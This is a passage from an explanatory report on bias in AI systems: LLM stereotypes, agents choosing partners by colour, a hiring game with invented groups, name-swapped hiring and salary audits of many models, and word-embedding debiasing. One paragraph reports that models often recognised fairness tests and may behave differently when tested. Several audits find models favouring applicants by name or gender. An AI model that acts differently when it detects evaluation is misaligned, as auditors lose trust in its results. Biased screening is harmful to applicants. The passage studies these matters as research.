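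The researchers then tried three changes to the prompt: explaining the error in advance, asking for reasons, and explaining the error afterwards and asking for a revised answer. To score each change, they took the representativeness ratio that a model's answers implied for a party's most distinctive position and divided it by the share of the party's supporters who actually held that position. For GPT-4 on the political questions, this score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the survey answers. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored about 11 before any change, already below the survey's 18, so a lower score does not always mean a more accurate model.

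If the survey is the right benchmark, these models exaggerate a real difference between the parties, so they do not show the first sign of rational proxy use. The experiment cannot test for the second sign because the models judged only whole parties and had no information about individual voters.

### Women portrayed as younger than men

Age is easier to check than political opinion. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women and men in the US workforce have had similar age distributions since 2009, and that occupations with more women do not have younger workers. It compares these findings with how online images and language models portray women and men.

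Human coders judged the age and gender of people in 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "intern". The women looked younger than the men on average. The researchers then grouped the occupations by industry and compared the images with census data. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the men were older in the images. The comparison used whole industries because the census data did not give age and gender together for single occupations, so the images may show a different mix of jobs from the one that people in an industry actually have.

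The age gap was larger in photographs of celebrities, whose real ages are public. On the film site IMDb, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men. This confirms that the gap isn't just the coders' impression, but the photographs may accurately record whom the film industry makes famous. A model trained on them could learn the real age gap among film stars and wrongly apply it to people in other jobs, such as accountants.

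Text models contain the same association. Guilbeault and colleagues placed the 3,495 categories on two scales in GPT-2 Large, female to male and young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models gave similar results. In the census, by contrast, the share of women in an occupation is not correlated with its workers' age. However, many of the categories are not occupations, and the habit of calling adult women "girls" could link the two scales regardless of what the models have learned about who does which job.

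The researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupations and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Some of this difference could be accurate, because women may well be younger than men in professions they entered recently. The workforce as a whole has no such gap, but some of the 54 occupations still could.

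ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Young women outscored young men, but older men scored highest. These effects were small, with each extra year of age adding about 0.04 points on average. At that rate, 1.6 years would add less than 0.1 points and 30 years about 1 point, which could change a ranking only among applicants with nearly equal scores.

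The second sign of rational proxy use is that gender stops affecting scores once a complete résumé is available, as it should if it only stands in for missing information about age and experience. Gender still affected the scores, because an additional year raised a man's score more than a woman's. But ChatGPT had written different résumés for men and women, so the résumés may have differed in other ways that justified different scores.

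If there is no real age difference, Bordalo and colleagues' theory can't explain this stereotype on its own, because it says that stereotypes exaggerate real differences. Film and advertising could plausibly create an age difference among the people who appear in pictures, and models and viewers could then generalise from those pictures. In a separate experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans searched Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things. Participants who chose a picture of a woman for an occupation then estimated the average age in that occupation to be 1.75 years lower than did those who had searched for unrelated pictures. Participants picked the pictures themselves, so those who already thought of an occupation's workers as young may have been more likely to choose a woman.

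### Agents that choose partners by colour

Researchers can avoid doubts about the benchmark by creating the groups themselves. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, using a simple video game. The players were agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

In the game, six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples on the other side. Both rowers have to paddle for the boat to move quickly. A player can also flail, which hardly moves the boat and makes a paddling partner lose points. Each player is purple or teal, and wears a badge that identifies it for the whole episode of two or eight races. The colour is easy to see, but an agent can't be certain from it how a player rows. To learn that, the agent has to watch the races and remember the badges.

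The agents trained with a community of 20 fixed players, ten purple and ten teal. Ten of the 20 always cooperated by paddling, and the other ten always flailed. The researchers varied only how many of the cooperators were purple, from none to all ten, and the rest were teal. Colour did not predict behaviour when five cooperators were purple, and predicted it perfectly when all ten were. After training, each agent played 50 episodes with new players whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

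The researchers counted how often an agent shared a boat with each kind of player and calculated

discrimination index = |PC − TC| + |PF − TF| − |PC − PF| − |TC − TF|

where P and T stand for purple and teal, and C and F for cooperator and flailer. Suppose that an agent shares 20 boats with purple cooperators, 20 with purple flailers, 5 with teal cooperators and 5 with teal flailers. The index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30, which means that the agent chooses by colour. If it had 20 boats with each kind of cooperator and 5 with each kind of flailer, the index would be −30, meaning that it chooses by behaviour. Random choices nearly always give a value between −10 and 10.

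Some agents had a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next and so can serve as a memory. Others responded only to what was currently on their screen.

| Memory | Races per episode | Average index, first race | Average index, last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

In the first race, no agent has seen the others row, so colour is the only guide. By the last race, agents with memory can use what they have seen, and they did discriminate less, as the second sign of rational proxy use requires. But their index fell by only 20% in the short episodes and 32% in the long ones. If they had used their experience fully, the index would have become strongly negative as they sought out cooperators of either colour.

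Choosing partners by colour for the whole episode can greatly reduce an agent's reward. In the researchers' mathematical version of the game, two cooperators earn 3 each and someone who cooperates with a flailer earns 0. If there are eight rounds and half of the potential partners cooperate, an agent that chooses by colour and never reacts to behaviour earns 12 on average, out of a maximum of 24. One that chooses by colour but leaves bad partners earns about 21, and one that also watches the other pairs and joins known cooperators from the second round earns 22.5. The trained agents with memory behaved more like the agent that never reacts than the one that leaves bad partners, although eight races were enough to try each of the other five players.

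The researchers found this surprising. Part of the explanation may be that following badges and boat speeds is hard to learn, while colour is visible at once. Some agents also had little to gain from learning to do so during training. In a community where all purple players cooperate, an agent that picks purple partners gains nothing by remembering badges, and it isn't told that the test community is different. Colour was an accurate proxy in the population it learned from and became inaccurate when the population changed. This second explanation works less well for agents from moderately biased communities, where remembering badges would have helped during training.

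The agents also departed from the theory in the opposite direction, by discriminating less than it predicts. An agent that only maximises its chance of a good first partner should always choose the better colour, even if the difference is slight. If 60% of purple players and 40% of teal players cooperate, always choosing purple finds a cooperator 60% of the time, while choosing purple 60% of the time and teal otherwise finds one 52% of the time. The agents' discrimination instead rose roughly in proportion to the bias in their training community. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents were hedging, because each episode contained only five players from the community and the link with colour varied between episodes.

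### Stereotypes about groups that do not differ

In the boat races, the agents learned a link between colour and behaviour that was real during training. A decision-maker may also come to treat groups differently when they have never differed. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that people can form inaccurate stereotypes by making choices that are each sensible. Someone who has a good experience with one group returns to it and never learns that the others are just as good.

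Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring game that Xuechunzi Bai and others had used with people. The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group, then learns immediately whether the chosen applicant succeeded and earns points if so. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

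The stratification index measures how strongly each group is concentrated in particular classes of job:

index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job shares

Entropy measures how evenly a group's hires are spread over the four classes. It is the sum of each class's share of the hires times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. It is 2 when the hires are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one class. If a group gets ten jobs, with seven in one class, two in another and one in a third, the entropy is 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.16, so the index for that group is 2 − 1.16 = 0.84.

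| One group's hires in the four classes | Index |
|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Of the models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest (1.83), and Qwen 2.5 72B scored lowest (0.89) when it reasoned before answering. After the game, people also described some groups as more competent or caring than others.

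The index has a weakness when a model hires some groups very rarely. If one group gets 37 jobs spread almost evenly over the classes and the other three groups get one job each, those three each score 2 and the overall index is about 1.5. A high score may therefore reflect either a general preference for one group or a tendency to give different groups different jobs, both of which are unequal treatment.

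Wu and colleagues repeated each game 30 times to check whether the models were reacting to the invented names. In most cases, the groups ended up in different jobs each time, about as unpredictably as with people, which suggests that the early results of each game determined the pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, it had one of the highest index values, 1.79, but its assignments varied much less between games than those of the other models. It may have been responding partly to the names, or to their order, which was the same in every round.

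Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors, although newer models do better on tests such as BBQ. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, so Claude 3 Haiku was at or below the level of random hiring. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models learn more from past outcomes. A low score in this game could therefore mean either that a model is fair or that it does not learn from the feedback. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

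### What made the models sort less

Asking models to reason first usually reduced the index, but often not significantly. Making their choices more random had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to try to be fair, described the city as one that valued diversity, or instructed the models to value equality and fairness. These prompts helped in some cases, but far less than changing the rewards.

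The effective change was a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group in a class of jobs earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. Almost all the models then scored below both random hiring and people who had the same bonus. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which remained biased.

The bonus amounts make this result less surprising. With ten vacancies in a class, hiring only one group earns a bonus of about 2.9, while spreading the jobs over all four groups earns about 6.7. Neither choice affects the chance of success, so spreading the jobs earns more points. The models responded to the new incentive, but this does not show that they had stopped treating some groups as better suited to some jobs. Wu and colleagues also note that where groups do differ in success, for instance because of education, requiring variety can reduce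 the number of successful hires.

In another version, the models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities, and some prompts included additional facts about each person. The table shows how much each addition lowered the index on average.

| Added facts | Reduction in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
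| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Group membership mattered less when the models had relevant facts about individuals, which looks like the second sign of rational proxy use. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the shape of a tattoo reduced sorting by ethnicity as much as age did. The researchers also assigned age and education at random, and their description of the game gives no reason to think either affected success. A model that stopped sorting people by ethnicity might have started sorting them by education on equally poor evidence, and the index would not have shown this.

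### Whether repeating a success is a mistake

In this game, sorting the groups doesn't reduce a model's expected number of successes, because every way of filling the 40 jobs produces 36 on average. The choices are also reasonable given what the player knows at first. Suppose an employer starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one Tufa doctor succeeds, the employer's estimate for Tufa doctors rises to 67%, while the estimate for the others stays at 50%. Hiring another Tufa doctor is then the best immediate choice, and each further success raises the estimate for Tufa doctors again.

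The version in which only 10% of hires succeeded helps to test this defence. After a failure, the same employer's estimate falls to 33%, so it makes sense to try another group. The models sorted less in this version, and GPT-4o without reasoning sorted less than random hiring would. They may only have switched after failures, without noticing that the groups were equal. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 without reasoning, which is harder to defend because it suggests the model often returned to groups that had mostly failed. With reasoning, it scored 0.31. When the success rates followed GPT-4o's own estimates for each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

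If nine of ten Tufa doctors succeed, an employer has good reason to keep hiring Tufa doctors but no evidence that Weki doctors, whom the employer has never tried, are worse. A careful employer would also notice that nearly everyone succeeds at every job and raise the estimate for all four groups. People who called some groups less competent after the game went beyond their evidence. The stratification index measures hires, not beliefs, so it does not show whether the models made the same mistake.

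Applicants lose out even when the employer does not. If one group gets nine of ten jobs as doctors, the other three groups share the remaining job, although their members are equally able. The employer may also lose when groups differ slightly. If the group it has settled on succeeds 90% of the time and another would succeed 95% of the time, the employer gives up one success in every 20 hires and never finds out. The airline in Onuchic's example similarly keeps its favoured pilot because nothing goes wrong.

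This sorting is a distortion by the first sign of rational proxy use, because the groups' true averages are identical. It also differs from the stereotypes that models learn from text, because the model's weights do not change during the game. The pattern depends on the record of earlier hires in the conversation and disappears when that record does. A recruitment system that kept such a record could carry the pattern over to new applicants. But employers usually wait much longer than one round to learn whether a hire has worked out, so the pattern would probably take longer to form.

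## Matched-application audits of model decisions

In the hiring game, language models formed preferences from their own record of hires. For an employer who uses a model to screen real applicants, a more immediate concern is whether the same application gets a different answer under a different name. A matched-pair audit tests this by submitting applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and comparing the decisions. Social scientists have long used such audits on human employers, so the models' results can be compared with a human baseline.

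### Field experiments on employers

Researchers can send employers fictitious written applications to test whether they treat equally qualified people differently. Surveys of workers cannot show this, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. Some researchers have sent pairs of actors to apply in person, but written applications avoid two problems with that method: two people never match exactly, and the actors know what the study is about.

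In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly gave one résumé in each pair a name common mainly among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common mainly among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington.

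Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This 3.2-percentage-point gap was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Names can suggest social class as well as race, but callback rates for individual names had little relation to the education of mothers who gave their children those names, so class probably explains little of the gap.

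*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger experiment, with over 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black applicants accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. On average, men and women were about equally likely to be contacted, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap near zero can conceal discrimination in both directions.

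### The same test on fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design with language models in place of employers. They built four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of 14 models, acting as a hiring manager, saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A similar test of gender used 48,048 pairs.

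Only the pairs that get two different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs with a yes only for the white name − pairs with a yes only for the Black name) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the table, positive numbers are gaps in favour of white or male names, and negative numbers are gaps in favour of Black or female names. Asterisks mark gaps whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

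| Model | Yes answers (race test) | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40* | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
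| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by almost exactly as much as the employers in the 2022 field experiment did. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the employers', but they put the employers' gap at 1.6 points instead of 2.1. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Two of those nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant after correction for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, and none significantly favoured men.

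The same percentage-point gap can mean different things when callback rates differ. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of the profiles, rejecting roughly 8% of those with white names and 10% of those with Black names. The human employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants.

A model's answers can also differ between names when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b answered differently for the two names in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total and twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its gap was near zero because 1,382 of these pairs favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black one. Some of the differences may come from preferences that vary between jobs, like those of the companies that favoured men or women. Others may be random, and separating the two would require submitting each application several times.

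The evidence for a change between generations of models is weaker than one would expect from the number of pairs, because it depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women. The correlation calculated from their published gaps is about 0.31 across 13 models, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Another reason for doubt is that GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of the profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The prompt was the same and the profiles were similar, so something else about the two runs may have differed.

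Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then, as methods matured, brought it back towards neutral. Three of OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The researchers did not compare any model before and after post-training. In tests with sentence pairs, post-training left stereotyped preferences largely in place. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for a system that reasons about each applicant before answering.

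### Salaries, names and gendered wording

Asking the model a different question can produce a gap in the other direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions.

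The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, pronouns, title (such as "Mr." or "Ms.") and some gendered wording. A male version might call the applicant "decisive" and a female one "empathetic". Field research has found that people do describe men and women in such terms, so the combination is realistic, but the main comparison can't show which of these differences changed the salary.

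The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models, in which they also paired male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. This let them separate the effect of the name line from the effect of the wording. For DeepSeek in the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.47% and the male wording raised it by 1.03%, so the name line accounted for 59% of the total gap of 2.50%. Asterisks mark statistically significant name effects, and all the wording effects were significant.

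| Model | Role | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47%* | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33%* | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19%* | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19% | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45% | +1.51% | +1.96% |
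| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99%* | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47% | +2.85% | +3.32% |

Where the name line had a significant effect, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. Removing names from applications would leave the effect of the wording. That effect is harder to call discrimination, because an employer might reasonably pay more for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager". But if people describe equally able men and women differently, a model that responds to the descriptions will still set lower pay for women.

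Simple instructions did not reliably narrow the gap. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the estimate only on the name, while still showing them the whole résumé, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations. The role with fairness training significantly narrowed the gap in 7 of 15 comparisons and widened it in 2.

These results conflict less with those of Gao and colleagues than they appear to. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews, but its higher salaries for men came from the wording, not the names. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile, because a male name raised its salary estimates in the recruiter role while a female name improved the chance of an interview. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but the questions also differ. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and women earn less than comparable men. A model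 could predict that gap accurately and still recommend women for interviews slightly more often. But an employer who used its estimates to set pay would perpetuate the gap.

Keita's team studied older models, including GPT-3.5, so newer ones may behave differently. Other research suggests that the kind of decision still matters in newer models. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, found that interview decisions began to favour Black and female candidates when hiring prompts included realistic context.

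### How the test changes the result

In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applications that differed only in the name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications.

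The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, about half the advantage in the aid study. The racial gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded a gap of more than half a percentage point in either direction.

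Several of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found were larger than that. One possible reason is that the two studies tested mostly different models, although Qwen3.5-397B was in both. Another is the choice of applications. A name is unlikely to change the decision on a profile that is clearly strong or clearly weak. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of profile and job, which probably included more borderline cases.

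Reasoning may also matter. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the ratings advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This exploratory check covered only hiring, but it is a reason to doubt that one-word answers predict a reasoning model's decisions.

The order of the applications affected the rankings. Being listed first of four raised an application by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of any demographic group was 0.049. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results reflect the design of the audit more than demographic bias. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the confidence interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero. An employer can also remove the average effect of position by shuffling the list, but shuffling would not remove an effect of names.

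Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When the models were shown the same request again and asked an open question about its purpose, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applications equal when the only difference was a detail such as a hobby, so the ties may have arisen only because the applications had the same content. The models almost never suspected a test when the four applicants had different qualifications (2% of cases) or when they saw one applicant at a time (0%). The one-at-a-time design that Gao and colleagues used is therefore unlikely to have made many models suspect a test.

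A scheduling error distorted one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks. After they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score about 0.3 points lower, but the error had paired those names with weaker applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications.

### Systems in use

Auditing a language model alone does not test the hiring product that an employer buys, which adds its own instructions, filters and ranking rules. A recruiter may also overrule the product's recommendations. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

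Field experiments can test such products indirectly, because the applications pass through whatever software the employer uses. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside companies that run employers' recruitment websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between employers. But their paper was published in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about language models.

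In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI studied how ChatGPT's replies vary with the user's name. The name belongs to the person asking for help rather than to someone the model is judging. A user called Lakisha might get less ambitious career advice than one called Emily even if the model would treat their job applications identically, so finding no difference in one kind of test does not rule out a difference in the other.

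### Dislike or statistical discrimination

A matched audit can show that a name changed a decision, but the same gap can have different causes. In the earlier example, the cutoff was 65 and two applicants both scored 70. An employer who relied on group averages hired only one of them when the test's reliability was 0.6, but hired both when it was 0.9. Another employer might believe that both groups average 60 but dislike the second group and take 5 points off its applicants' estimates. At a reliability of 0.6, the estimates are 66 and 61, so this employer also hires only the first applicant. At 0.9 they are 69 and 64, and the second applicant is still rejected.

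American law prohibits both kinds of discrimination, so Kline and colleagues measured unequal treatment "however motivated". The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because better information would reduce discrimination only by the first employer.

To separate the causes, an audit has to vary the information in the application as well as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this with stronger and weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. They argued that neither doubt about Black applicants' skills nor dislike of them explains this well. Employers who doubt a group's skills should give more weight to its members' credentials, and employers who reject applicants out of dislike lose more when the applicant is stronger. They suggested that some employers may stop reading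 when they see a Black-sounding name, or may sort Black applicants into coarser categories, as in Fryer and Jackson's model.

This evidence is weak, however. The two increases differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Callbacks are also yes-or-no decisions, so if employers place most Black applicants well below the cutoff, the same improvement will lift fewer of them above it. Phelps's theory could therefore also explain the pattern.

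In a later audit, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates in 2016 and 2017, randomly adding extra credentials, such as programming and data-analysis skills, to some. In jobs where employers can rely on checkable criteria, two of these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by about 4 percentage points, enough to close it, but they did not narrow it in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement. The first result looks like statistical discrimination. The second could reflect dislike, or the credentials may have revealed little about the qualities those employers wanted.

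Varying the information about applicants is much easier with a language model. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who all work at the freelance marketplace Malt, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score every combination of 10,800 freelancer profiles and 16 projects on a ten-point scale. On average, Arabic-sounding and female names had no significant effect. But men with Arabic-sounding names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names when both matched the project perfectly, and about 0.045 points higher when both lacked experience. Aigner and Cain's theory predicts this pattern when an employer considers the information about one group less reliable, because the employer then rates both strong and weak applicants from that group closer to the group's average. However, a lack of reputation on the platform counted more heavily against men with Arabic-sounding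 names, which does not fit the theory. All these differences are tiny compared with the 2.25 points the model deducted for too little experience.

The reversed gaps that Gao and colleagues found are hard to explain as associations copied from the training text. A model that only reproduced the associations measured in web text with WEAT should favour white men, as GPT-3.5-turbo did.

Group averages alone do not explain the results favouring Black names either. Black Americans have higher unemployment and lower average pay than white Americans, so a model that treated those figures as evidence of ability would rate Black applicants lower. A model that treated the groups as equally able would show no gap. An employer in Phelps's model would favour Black names only if they believed that Black applicants were more productive than white applicants with the same résumé. This is possible, because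 someone who has faced discrimination may have needed more ability to get the same jobs. If the audited models make this inference, the advantage should be largest for applicants with impressive work histories and disappear for those who have never had a job.

Less reliable information about Black applicants could also reverse the gap, because unreliable information helps weak candidates. Black applicants' advantage should then be greatest in models that accept nearly everyone, since only weak candidates are near the cutoff in those models. But GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted the most applicants, was the only model that favoured white names.

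Post-training is a more likely source. If it rewards answers that avoid disadvantaging Black people and women, a model could learn to slightly favor any applicant whose application suggests they are Black or female. This preference would be the reverse of the dislike in Becker's theory, and it would remain however much other information the application contained. Researchers could test this by running the same audit on a model before and after post-training, with increasingly detailed applications.

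## Experiments that edit a model's internal representations

Researchers can test how a name affects a model's decision by editing the vectors the model computes from an application, rather than the application itself. If removing information about race closes the gap in decisions between two applicants who differ only in name, the model was probably using that information, and the edit might also work as a remedy. But an edit can also close the gap by damaging the model so badly that it rejects everyone. An edit that doesn't change the decisions is hard to interpret too, because the model may also store the information elsewhere.

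### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2016, for fixed word embeddings. It has four steps.

1. Find the gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he".
2. List the words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen", and exempt them.
3. Subtract from every other word's vector the part that lies along the gender direction.
4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally close to every neutral word.

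If w is a word's vector and d is the gender direction, the third step is

edited w = w − [(w · d) / (d · d)] × d

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has (3, 1) for "he" and (1, 3) for "she", so d is (−2, 2) and d · d is 8. If w is the vector for "nurse", (2, 4), then w · d is 4. The edit subtracts half of d from w, which moves "nurse" to (3, 3).

| Word | Vector | Inner products with "he" and "she" | Edited vector | New inner products |
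|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 4) | 10 and 14 | (3, 3) | 12 and 12 |
| engineer | (5, 3) | 18 and 14 | (4, 4) | 16 and 16 |

Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The edited vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests of word meaning.

The list of words exempt from the edit matters as much as the subtraction. Bolukbasi and colleagues labelled a small set by hand and trained a classifier to find the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "wolf cub" and "au lait" on the resulting list, but not "godfather". They also found that, among strongly gendered analogies, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones still held after the edit, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones.

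They replaced the list with a rule that uses two directions, one from pairs such as "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". The rule edits a word only if it leans more along the stereotyped direction than the first. After editing, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones remained. The test may overstate how well the rule works, since stereotyped analogies also helped to define it.

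### Gender that survives the edit

In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the edited vectors still contained a lot of information about gender. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender before the edit and clustered the 1,000 edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had leaned the same way.

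Adding a third number to the toy vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose this number is high for words that often appear near "caring" and is the same for both pronouns. The gender direction then has a 0 in third place, so the edit doesn't change the number. If it is 5 for "nurse", 4 for "nanny", 1 for "engineer" and 0 for "mechanic", sorting the words by it still separates the first two from the last two. The association with "caring" acts as a proxy for the gender information that the edit removed.

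This result seems to contradict a theorem that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in the same year. They proved that, under certain conditions, projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. For word2vec, they count a word as unbiased with respect to "he" and "she" if its PMI with both is the same, so that a perfectly fitted vector has equal inner products with the two context vectors. After projection, the word's vector is at right angles to the difference between the pronouns. If every context vector is λ times the matching word vector, then

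edited word · (context "he" − context "she") = λ × edited word · (he − she) = 0

and the two inner products are equal. Training on a text that associated "nurse" equally with both pronouns would have given the same equality.

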